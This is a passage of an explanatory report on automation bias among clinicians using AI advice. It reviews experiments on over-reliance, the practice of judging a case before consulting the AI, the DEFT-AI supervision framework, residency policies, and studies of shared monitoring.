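Interviews suggest that clinicians check AI answers in very different ways. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice most often mentioned comparing an LLM's answer with guidelines and established clinical resources. They also relied on their own expertise, and one pointed out that noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge". The US and Dutch primary care physicians in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described using their own knowledge and gut feeling and looking at the references the model gave. They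 also described rereading the answer and asking the model further questions, neither of which adds an independent source.

A randomised trial published in 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, offers some reassuring evidence from practice. Researchers tried to distinguish physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They concluded that physicians did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and a few wrongly accepted suggestions would hardly show in such a comparison.

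### What lowers checking

A long run of correct advice gives people less reason to check. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the errors. Lyell and colleagues also cite older research suggesting that people become worse at catching a machine's failures as it becomes more accurate.

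Users also defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. In the prescribing experiment, students who used the reference spent 34% of their time in it when the list had three medicines and 20% when it had eight. Given the median time per patient, that is very roughly 18 seconds of reading per medicine on the short lists and 8 on the long ones. But students looked up the unsafe medicine about as often in both cases, and their error rates with wrong alerts were similar. They may have saved most of the time on medicines that seemed harmless.

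The evidence on workload is not clear-cut. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation while they were reading drug information, and this had no detectable effect on over-reliance. However, the half-finished order stayed on the screen, which made it easy to resume, and a nurse called to another bed doesn't have that help. Another analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed the unsafe medicine had a lower mental load than those who caught it. Some of the errors may have come from too little effort, in which case a quiet shift would not be enough to ensure that people check.

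Findings on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. They also ran their own experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. For half the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

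The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common type of DNA test. Even a partial shift towards the AI's prediction can move an estimate across that threshold. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI predicts 40%, moving halfway gives 30%. A sample with too few tumour cells may then go for testing, and the test can miss a mutation.

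In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), participants changed a right answer to a wrong one after a wrong prediction. The 7% understates how often wrong predictions misled people, because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, with 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without. The errors made with the countdown were larger, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, chance could explain the difference. There is stronger evidence that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

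Relying more on the AI when time is short can be sensible. On average, the AI made the pathologists' estimates more accurate, and the countdown reduced their accuracy when they worked alone. Hospitals should worry mainly about tasks where staff are short of time and the AI has known weaknesses. Rosbach and colleagues also note that clinical pressure usually comes from a high number of cases, so a countdown imitates it poorly.

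### Training, reminders and exposure to failures

Lyell and colleagues report that, by 2017, training people about automation bias, prompting them to check the machine's output and exposing them to its failures had all achieved little. Most of the research they draw on comes from aviation and process control, so it applies only indirectly to wards. Their own students made frequent errors despite clear instructions to double-check, as did the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. The instructions may still have helped the students a little, but every student received them, so there was no comparison group to show any effect.

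A general warning is limited because it applies equally to all advice. A nurse who knows that 5% of alerts are wrong still doesn't know which ones. The traffic light described earlier gave physicians information about each recommendation, and those who saw it scored higher.

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect clinicians more than knowledge about bias. Experience reduced the harm among the radiologists in Dratsch's study, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, found that level of training had a strong protective effect (an odds ratio of 0.09). Because the sample was so small, the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result. If the pattern is real, the clinicians who most need to check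 AI advice are the least able to do it alone. Training might therefore help more if it covered a tool's particular weaknesses, though none of these studies tested this. For example, if a hospital finds that its sepsis score often misses patients on steroids, it can teach nurses not to be reassured by a low score in those patients.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI

Clinicians can also make their own assessment before they see the AI's. A nurse might examine the patient, record a level of concern and the main reason for it, and then open the AI's risk score. The nurse's recorded judgement doesn't depend on the score, though a wrong body weight or a missing test result could still make both wrong.

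A nurse who records a judgement before seeing the score can also tell when to look further. In the earlier table of 100 invented patients, checking only the 33 cases where the nurse and the score disagreed could correct 12 of the 19 wrong final decisions. A nurse who sees the score first may never notice some of these disagreements. Supervisors use the same principle when they ask trainees for their own reasoning first.

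The trial of a customised GPT-4 by Everett and colleagues also tested whether it matters when physicians consult the AI. Of the 70 participants, 43 first answered each case using conventional resources such as UpToDate or Google. They then gave GPT-4 the case and their answers, read its opinion, and kept or revised their answers. The other 27 could use GPT-4 from the start. The physicians' reasoning scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. GPT-4 alone scored 87%.

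Both ways of using the AI were clearly better than conventional resources alone. The 3-point difference between them could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient.

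This result is evidence against judging first as a way to raise average scores, but it is weak evidence on whether judging first protects against wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 scored higher than physicians working without it, so anything that increased its influence would tend to raise scores. In the second-opinion group, GPT-4 was also given the physicians' answers and often repeated their diagnoses, so it added less. Physicians can avoid this by writing down their judgement and giving the AI only the case.

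Physicians in the second-opinion group recorded their own answers before consulting GPT-4, so the researchers could compare their scores before and after. Scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Physicians who saw the AI first may have lost right answers too, but nobody can identify those cases because there are no earlier answers to compare. A hospital that wants to know when its AI misleads staff therefore has a reason to collect first judgements, at least for a sample of patients. In this trial, the second-opinion group took only about a minute longer per case, a difference that chance could explain.

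### Suggestions during the consultation

Some tools make it hard for clinicians to form their own judgment first because they give advice while the clinician is still gathering information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that transcribes the conversation with the patient and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to be held with or without the assistant.

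After statistical adjustment, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. In the consultations without it, the assistant still ran in the background, hidden from physicians. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% where they could not.

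The second figure is a baseline that many studies of over-reliance lack. Physicians made many of the same errors by themselves, so the assistant can't be blamed for every shared error. The remaining 17 points suggest over-reliance, but the confidence interval (−2.7 to 36.8) includes both no effect and a very large one. The high baseline also suggests that clinicians who make their own diagnosis first will often reach the same wrong one as the assistant.

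In an exploratory analysis, the assistant improved accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and reduced it by about 8 points on the easiest. Physicians may have abandoned sound answers to easy cases because they saw alternatives on the screen. The assistant's benefit also seemed smaller when physicians had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could be chance. Physicians could not use outside references in either condition, so the study does not show whether a second source would have helped. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and this is a reason to seek independent confirmation of the benefit.

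### Anchoring on one's own mistake

Clinicians who write down an answer before seeing the AI's may become too attached to their own. People tend to give too much weight to the first figure or idea they encounter, an effect called anchoring, and a clinician's own first diagnosis can be an anchor just as an AI's can. For example, a physician who has written "pneumonia" may dismiss an AI's correct suggestion of a blood clot in the lung.

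Research on advice gives this objection some support. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's, although moving halfway would generally be more rational if the advice is well meant and independent. People seem to move further for algorithms. In one study, family doctors estimating cancer risk moved 54% of the way on average. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment gave slightly more weight to their own estimates than to the AI's, and seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted them, whether or not the AI was right. Since at least two weeks separated the two rounds, this may reflect settled opinions more than attachment to a written answer.

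In the experiment with 46 physicians, the physicians kept about a third of their wrong first answers after seeing a correct answer from the LLM, which also fits the objection. But they all answered alone first, so nobody knows how many would have accepted the correct answer if they had seen it at the start. The Everett trial did vary the order, and physicians anchoring on their first answers would explain its result for diagnosis and next steps, but GPT-4's tendency to repeat those answers would explain it equally well. A trial that varied both the order and the correctness of the advice, and hid the physician's answer from the AI, could distinguish between these explanations.

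The case for judging first is strongest where the AI is unproven or no better than the staff, or where wrongly following it would do much more harm than wrongly ignoring it. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 95% of cases and the nurse in 85%. If their errors are independent, the nurse alone would be wrong and the AI right in about 14% of cases, and the reverse would be true in about 4%. Judging first can help the nurse keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, but it can also lead the nurse to reject the AI's correction. It reduces total errors here only if the share of the 4% in which it saves a right answer is more than three times the share of the 14% in which it loses a correction. If the nurse and the AI were equally accurate, the first share would only have to be larger than the second.

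When their answer differs from the AI's, clinicians can reduce the risk of anchoring by going back to the patient or the reference without favouring their own answer. For urgent alerts, the first judgement has to be quick. A nurse can record a concern score from 0 to 10 in a few seconds, but a system that hides a sepsis alert until the nurse has written a paragraph could delay treatment.

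## Clinical supervision that covers the use of AI

When nurses record their level of concern before opening an AI's risk score, a supervisor can see what they thought without the software's influence. A supervisor may also notice an error that the nurse or doctor missed. But the two professions use the term "clinical supervision" for different activities, which catch different errors.

### Reflection in nursing and oversight in medicine

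In nursing, clinical supervision is regular, structured reflection on one's practice with a trained colleague. *Clinical supervision in public hospitals in Lesotho* distinguishes it from managerial oversight, which concerns operations and the organisation's performance. Most nursing models use three functions that Brigid Proctor described in 1987. *Evaluation of an inter-professional training program for student clinical supervision in Australia* says she adapted them for British counsellors from an American scheme for social workers.

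In Proctor's model, the normative function of supervision covers standards, the formative covers knowledge and skill, and the restorative covers support for the person doing the work. If a nurse trusted a low risk score and the patient collapsed an hour later, the nurse and supervisor might discuss when the ward's protocol requires a call to the doctor (normative), which signs pointed to trouble (formative), and how the nurse has coped since (restorative).

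A supervision session usually starts with a nurse's account of a situation. South Tees Hospitals' *NHS professional nurse advocates* describes sessions for individuals or groups, and *Clinical supervision effectiveness in NHS nursing, medical and allied health professionals* defines supervision as a safe and confidential space. *From Isolation to Integration* explains that supervisors in this English model learn to ask non-directive questions, which help people reach their own conclusions. NHS England's *Professional nurse advocate A-EQUIP model* recommends one trained supervisor for every 5 to 20 nurses, depending on the setting, but leaves the number of hours to each employer.

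This format is weak at catching AI-related errors because nurses choose what to bring and can only bring errors they know about. A nurse who passed over a patient because the dashboard showed "low risk" may never learn of the mistake if a colleague on the next shift dealt with it.

In medicine, clinical supervision mostly means that a senior doctor oversees and teaches a trainee. The senior may watch a procedure, also examine the patient, or listen to the trainee's plan and approve it. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) distinguishes direct supervision, in which the senior is present or on the line and can influence care immediately, from debriefing, which happens after contact with the patient. Medicine and nursing use both forms, but nurses' formal sessions are nearly always debriefing.

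| Problem | Senior present or on the line | Reflective session weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong treatment that an AI proposed and nobody has given yet | Can stop it | Too late |
| Deteriorating patient whom the software did not flag | Can act, but only after seeing the patient or hearing of a worry | Too late for this patient, but may change how the nurse watches others |
| Habit of accepting low scores without looking | Hard to see in a single case | May emerge from several cases |
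| Fading unaided skill | Visible if the senior asks for a judgement made without AI | Visible only if they work through a case together |
| Repeated fault in the software | Can look like one person's mistake | May emerge when several nurses in a group describe similar cases |

Seniors are away from the bedside most of the time, so even in medicine they hear of many decisions hours later. A senior can stop a mistake only if the trainee calls before acting, and trainees who trust a wrong AI answer have little reason to call. A supervisor therefore has to name the situations that always require a call, such as a decision to send home a patient with chest pain, however confident the trainee is or the AI's answer sounds.

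### DEFT-AI step by step

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for discussing AI in supervision. It is a review article in the New England Journal of Medicine for doctors who supervise students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Besides deskilling and never-skilling, Abdulnour and colleagues warn of "mis-skilling", in which learners adopt an AI's errors as correct practice. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students failed to notice wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios.

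The DEFT-AI plan adds AI to an older teaching sequence of diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. HealthManagement's summary, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, describes the steps.

1. Diagnosis: the supervisor asks how the learner summarised the problem and arrived at the possible diagnoses. The supervisor then asks which AI tool the learner used, with what prompts, and whether its suggestions replaced the learner's own thinking or added to it.
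2. Evidence: the learner gives the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and explains what the tool is for, where it is weak and what supports its use.
3. Feedback: the learner reflects first on what went wrong or could improve, and the supervisor responds to that reflection.
4. Teaching: the supervisor fills gaps in medical knowledge and in the use of AI, including how to compare its output with guidelines or expert opinion.
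5. AI recommendation: they agree how the learner should use AI next time. For risky or uncertain tasks, Abdulnour and colleagues recommend working as a "centaur", who divides the work and keeps the critical decisions. For well-defined, low-risk tasks, a learner can work as a "cyborg", who goes back and forth with the AI throughout.

In an invented case, a 72-year-old man arrives in the emergency department with sudden pain in his left side. The resident gives the supervising doctor a list of possible causes, in order: a kidney stone, a kidney infection and a strained muscle. The resident says a chatbot helped with the list, and wants to give painkillers and arrange a scan for the morning.

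The supervisor asks the resident for the facts of the case and then for the exact prompt, which was "72-year-old man, sudden left flank pain, blood in urine". The resident says the man smokes heavily and fainted at home before he came in, but neither fact was in the prompt.

Next, the supervisor asks what supports a kidney stone and what counts against it. The pain and the blood fit, but the fainting fits poorly, and a first stone at 72 would be somewhat unusual. The supervisor then asks what could kill this man tonight, and the resident thinks of a leaking aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can cause the same pain. The supervisor stops the discussion there and leaves the remaining steps until the patient is safe. They phone a surgeon and take an ultrasound machine to the bedside, where it can show within minutes whether the artery is enlarged.

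Later, the supervisor asks the resident what to change. The resident first answers that the chatbot missed the aneurysm. It did, but the resident had left out the fainting and then accepted a list with no immediately fatal cause on it, without consulting anything else. The supervisor explains how an aneurysm can imitate a kidney stone, and they look up how to assess an older patient with such pain. They agree that for undiagnosed pain the resident will write a list of possible causes before asking the chatbot what is missing. The resident can still use the chatbot freely to improve the wording of a discharge letter.

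The supervisor's knowledge of medicine and a fuller set of facts saved the patient in this example. If the resident had passed on only what was in the prompt, the supervisor might well have thought of a kidney stone too. It would be better for trainees to present the facts before the chatbot's list, because hearing the list first, as this supervisor did, makes independent judgement harder. When a mistake could be fatal, the supervisor should hear the history from the patient.

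The HealthManagement summary also suggests that trust can grow when the AI and the clinician reach the same conclusion, but in this case both could easily have diagnosed a kidney stone.

Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from a US hospital system, reduces DEFT-AI to three questions for ward rounds: what the trainee asked the AI, how the trainee verified the answer, and how it changed the trainee's thinking. The second question matters most for catching errors because it shows whether the trainee consulted anything outside the AI. Ochsner allows three minutes for every presentation, which adds up to 45 minutes on a round of 15 patients. Many supervisors will therefore have to choose the cases where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

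### A nurse and a deterioration score

Abdulnour and colleagues designed DEFT-AI for medical training. The illustrative adaptation below, which nobody has tested, applies it to a nurse's use of a deterioration score. Some of its questions follow Heslin (2026). *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* proposes a four-stage conversation for when a learner and the software disagree. The learner and supervisor state the disagreement openly, explore the reasons on each side, evaluate what the software may have left out, and decide what to do and how to document it. Heslin's plan is also untested.

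In one case, a nurse followed a low score and the patient deteriorated. In the other, a nurse overrode a high score, did not call the doctor, and the patient stayed well.

| Step | Followed a low score, patient deteriorated | Overrode a high score, patient stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | What did you think of the patient before you saw the score? | What made you doubt the score? |
| Evidence | Which readings did not fit a low risk? How old were the readings behind the score? | Which readings supported the alert? Did you repeat them? |
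| Feedback | At what point would you call now? | Would the decision look as sound if the patient had deteriorated? |
| Teaching | Signs that the score may leave out, such as new confusion | What the protocol requires after an alert |
| AI recommendation | Rate your concern before opening the score | Note the reason for overriding it and a time to look again |

The second case is easier to misjudge. If the score gave as many false alerts as the Epic Sepsis Model, a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would be right almost nine times in ten, and those good outcomes could strengthen a dangerous habit. The supervisor should ask what the nurse knew and did at the time, and give less weight to how the patient fared. Discussing a few alerts picked at random would also help, because nurses are more likely to remember the dramatic ones.

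The nurse may have forgotten what the screen showed by the time of the session, so a printout of the score and the readings behind it, with the patient's identity removed, would help. If the software missed a deteriorating patient, the nurse should report it at once rather than wait for the session, since the software may be missing others. If the case first comes up in supervision, confidentiality could get in the way of reporting it, so the supervisor and the nurse should agree at the outset that dangers to patients will be reported outside supervision.

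Heslin also suggests asking the AI why its answer differs from the learner's, which may reveal that the software lacked a fact. But many risk scores offer no explanation, and explanations did little to protect clinicians in the experiments described earlier. The nurse and supervisor should therefore also return to the patient's readings.

### Rules for residency programmes

A good conversation about AI depends partly on whether trainees know that their seniors expect one. MaineHealth, a health system in the US state of Maine, found that its residents and fellows (doctors in subspecialty training) were already using AI, both through the hospital's own platforms and on their own initiative, while their programme had no shared approach to discussing, supervising or teaching it. The national body that accredits such programmes had no policy on AI either. In 2026, after a structured debate at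 Northeastern University's Roux Institute, MaineHealth proposed a framework with four parts:

- what trainees may do with AI in each kind of task
- how senior doctors should supervise its use as it happens
- how to include AI in existing teaching sessions
- how the programme as a whole should govern AI

The most useful part of the framework may be its expectations for each task, because they can spare a tired trainee from having to decide at night how to use AI. For example, a programme could let residents draft a discharge summary with AI but require them to write their own list of diagnoses before consulting the AI. The framework is a proposal drawn from the debate and published work, and MaineHealth has reported no results from using it.

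Oregon Health & Science University's *AI Use in GME* (2026), a binding policy for residency and fellowship programmes in force since February 2026, requires users to disclose any use of AI in clinical, educational or scholarly work, including the tool and its purpose. Supervisors and trainees share responsibility for the accuracy of their AI-assisted work, which gives a supervisor a reason to ask how the trainee checked an answer. Asking about every AI-assisted sentence in a note would soon make disclosure a formality, so programmes may do better to concentrate on uses that affect a decision.

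### Practice without AI

A supervisor can also require trainees to do some work without AI. Abdulnour and colleagues include this in the evidence step, where learners may have to present a case unaided so that the supervisor can see whether they rely too much on the tool. Ochsner recommends replacing one written case report in each teaching block with an oral presentation given without notes or AI. It also recommends a "commit-then-consult" rule on the ward, which requires trainees to state their own view before asking the AI.

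AI scribes draft notes from the conversation with the patient. AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) summarises a pilot in a residency programme. The researchers recommend that trainees master writing notes before they use a scribe, and that they edit every draft. Deciding what to write is part of learning to diagnose, and a trainee who has never done it may not notice what a draft leaves out.

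These exercises keep a skill in use. They also let the supervisor judge that skill, which is not possible from AI-assisted work. The Polish colonoscopy study gives experienced staff a reason to take part too, even though a later trial found no lasting loss. Nobody seems to have established how much unaided practice a clinician needs to preserve a skill, or how often.

Training staff to work without AI should not harm patients. A hospital should hesitate to withhold an AI that helps doctors find more cancers just so that staff can practise without it. Staff can practise on past cases or in simulation. On the ward, they can make their own judgement first, then check the AI's answer before acting. A supervisor could give a nurse ten old cases with the AI's scores hidden, ask which patients need a doctor within the hour, and then reveal the scores, including two or three that were wrong. Ten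 cases are too few to measure a small decline in skill, since each mistake lowers the result by ten percentage points, but they would reveal a nurse who struggles badly without the scores.

### Evidence that supervision improves care

Snowdon and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2015 and reviewed 17 studies of supervision in general. Supervision improved how staff delivered care in 12 of the 14 studies that measured it, and patients' health in three of six. None of the three studies of patients' experience found an effect. Only three of the 17 studies were randomised trials, and eight compared a single group before and after supervision began, so other changes could explain some of the improvement.

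The three resuscitation studies are the most relevant to AI, because they tested whether discussing an emergency afterwards changes what people do in the next one. In all three, teams that reviewed their resuscitations gave better chest compressions. The effect on patients was less consistent. In one study, children were more likely to survive in good neurological condition (odds ratio 2.47, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 5.78), but a larger study in adults found no difference (1.02, 0.70 to 1.48).

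In these studies, monitors and defibrillators kept an exact record of each team's compressions. Discussions of AI usually lack such a record, but a hospital could give supervisors a similar one by storing the AI's advice with the clinician's first and final judgements.

Direct supervision helped residents follow guidelines for emergency patients in two studies, but made no difference in an outpatient clinic. Snowdon and colleagues left out measures of patient safety, which an earlier review had covered. That review linked supervision to fewer adverse outcomes in high-risk procedures such as surgery, where a senior clinician can step in immediately.

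Closer supervision does not always reduce errors. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) had 22 senior physicians on a general medical service supervise in two ways, in random order. They either joined the residents' working rounds on patients already admitted or stayed away from those rounds but remained available. Joining the rounds did not significantly reduce medical errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Closer supervision of resident physicians doesn't curb medical errors, study finds* reports that when the senior physician was there, interns, the most junior doctors, spoke less and residents felt less autonomous.

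Both arms of this trial included supervision, so it does not show that supervision is useless. The interns' silence is relevant to AI because DEFT-AI depends on trainees explaining what they thought and what they asked the AI. A senior whose presence makes them say less will learn little about either.

The evidence for nurses' reflective supervision is weaker. *Understanding the Contexts Where Clinical Supervision Is Implemented* notes that many of the studies claiming benefits rely on self-reports from a modest sample of nurses at a single site. *The Impact of Clinical Supervision on the Mental Health Nursing Workforce* (McDonough, Rhodes and Procter, 2024) found mostly positive associations in 28 articles, but mixed results for competence and burnout. Competence matters most for catching AI errors, and a nurse who feels better supported after supervision may still miss a wrong score.

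No published trial seems to have tested whether supervision reduces automation bias. None of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised did, and DEFT-AI appears to have no published evaluation either. Later work extends the plan without testing it. For example, *From authoring to editing* uses the plan's categories of risk to propose what trainees should learn about reviewing AI-written notes, with exercises in which they look for errors and omissions after a simulated consultation.

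A trial of DEFT-AI in supervision would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign teams to supervision with or without it for three months, then give everyone the same simulated cases, some with right AI advice and some with wrong. They would need both kinds because clinicians who distrusted all AI advice would do well on a test with only wrong advice.

### Supervisors' knowledge of AI

One objection is that supervisors often know less about AI tools than the people they supervise. *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* reports that most clinicians trained before these tools existed and have limited confidence in supervising reasoning that involves AI. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* concludes that teachers will have to learn alongside their learners, many of whom will have more experience with AI. Trainees may not have had much instruction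 either. In a 2026 survey cited by Ochsner, 88.7% of US medical students used ChatGPT but only 31.6% reported any formal teaching on AI.

However, experience with a tool is different from the ability to judge its answers. The supervisor in the aneurysm example needed to know what can cause sudden pain in an older man, and could have asked the same questions without having used a chatbot. The resident could show the supervisor how the tool works.

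This reply is weaker for errors that come from the tool. A supervisor who doesn't know that a risk score updates only every few hours cannot warn a nurse that it may be out of date. Abdulnour and colleagues accept that most teachers cannot fully evaluate an AI tool. The hospital could instead give supervisors a single page on each tool, stating which data the tool uses, how often it updates and for which patients it tends to be wrong. Many supervisors also need help with supervision itself, since *Supervision training in healthcare* reports that they consistently lack training in it.

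### Seniors whom the AI misleads

Supervisors can also fall for the same wrong advice as their trainees. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists at three levels of experience rated correctly in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described earlier.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
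|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Moderate experience gave readers little protection against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) reports that inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than moderately or very experienced readers to follow suggestions that wrongly raised the level of suspicion, but concludes that all three groups are prone to the bias. The effect on the most experienced readers surprised Dratsch, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that publicised the study.

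*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the breast-imaging simulation mentioned earlier, compared ten residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth. All had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents recommended the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 15 invented cases. The junior residents' accuracy was 45.3% when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was wrong and 77.3% when it was right. The senior residents' accuracy hardly changed (89.3% and 90.7%).

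For cancers that the AI rated too low, the junior residents chose the right step in 12 of 25 answers (48%) and the senior residents in 24 of 25 (96%). Both percentages come from small samples.

Differences between the tasks probably explain why fourth-year residents appeared to resist wrong advice better than radiologists with far more experience. The residents read written descriptions of the images, so someone had already found the lesion and described its features, whereas the radiologists had to find and interpret it themselves. The AI's errors in the simulation were also large, with risk estimates 33 to 80 percentage points away from the correct ones. Senior residents seem to have recognised these errors, since their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 among junior residents. Subtler errors might have misled both groups. Neither study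 had a condition without AI, so neither shows how much of each group's error came from the advice.

Going by the mammography result, if a very experienced reader had the final say after seeing the same wrong AI suggestion, accuracy would rise from the inexperienced readers' 19.8% to 45.5%, though most of the ratings would still be wrong. A supervisor who looked at the image before seeing the AI's suggestion or hearing the trainee's opinion might do better. Supervisors can't do this for every patient, but they can when a wrong answer would be serious and hard to reverse.

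### Trainees who hide their use

A supervisor can't discuss AI use that a trainee conceals. Ochsner warns that when seniors never show how they use AI, residents use it badly and in private. Trainees may keep quiet because the supervisor who hears about a lapse may also assess them, and because colleagues may think less of a doctor who relied on AI.

Programmes can require trainees to disclose their use of AI, as OHSU does, or inspect records of it. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that supervisors periodically review logs of learners' exchanges with AI, alongside ordinary discussion and wider audits. Logs would show what the trainee asked, so supervisors would not have to rely on memory. But a hospital can log only the tools it provides, and close inspection may encourage trainees to use chatbots on their own phones, where patients' data are less safe.

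Making the question routine may work better. A supervisor who asks everyone "What did you look at, and what changed your mind?" does not single out AI as something to confess, and will also hear about guidelines and colleagues. Supervisors can also describe a case in which an AI misled them. Where staffing allows, someone who does not grade the trainee should lead these discussions. Nursing's confidential sessions already come close to this arrangement.

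Having trainees present cases without AI helps even when they don't disclose that they used it to prepare, because a supervisor can ask unexpected questions to tell whether they understand the case. If trainees who prepared with AI can explain why the diagnosis fits, what would rule it out and what to do if the patient gets worse, they have learned something from the tool. Those who can't explain these things need help with the medicine, whether or not they used AI.

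## Second checks and discussion among colleagues

Nurses and doctors can also turn to colleagues, who are usually easier to reach than a supervisor and don't grade them. A colleague can watch the same screen to help catch the AI's mistakes, or assess the patient without knowing what the AI proposed. A team can meet days later to discuss how its members used the AI. Having two people watch one screen is the easiest of these checks to arrange, but it has done worst in experiments.

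### Two people watching one machine

The most direct test comes from simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered a red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and displayed an instruction for each, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

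The events were easy to notice. In an earlier experiment with the same software, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students with the aid missed 2.44.

In an experiment published in an aviation psychology journal, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that adding a co-pilot made no significant difference to how often participants missed unannounced events or followed wrong instructions. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

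That conclusion is slightly too strong. If one watcher misses 31% of unannounced events, two independent watchers would both miss about 10%, or 0.6 out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the researchers should have detected an improvement that large, but they could easily have missed an improvement of half an event. A second watcher may therefore help a little, but far less than if the two worked independently.

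The researchers also gave three groups different training. They told the first group that it could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and the second that it must. They taught the third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third did significantly better than the others. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. No form of training reduced omission errors, perhaps because an unannounced event, unlike a wrong instruction, does not prompt people to apply what they have learned.

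This is a modest exception to the poor record of training about automation bias, since even the third group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Professional experience doesn't remove the problem either. Skitka reports that automation bias appeared in a companion study of two-pilot crews, although that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

Two nurses looking at a dashboard that shows "low risk" are in much the same position as the students. Neither has a cue to look at the patient, and each can assume the other would speak up.

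### Less effort when another person shares the task

That assumption can lead to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Skitka and colleagues did not record how often each person checked the gauges, so their experiment can't show whether loafing occurred. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted the checks in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could check each diagnosis by opening two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation, whom they could not see or talk to, and knew that only the pair's joint result would count.

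Participants working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for those with a partner. Pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked. The difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137, so pairs achieved only about half of the expected gain. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner slightly less.

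That experiment measured checking but not error detection, because the system made no mistakes. Cymek's next study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for participants to find. Those who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's.

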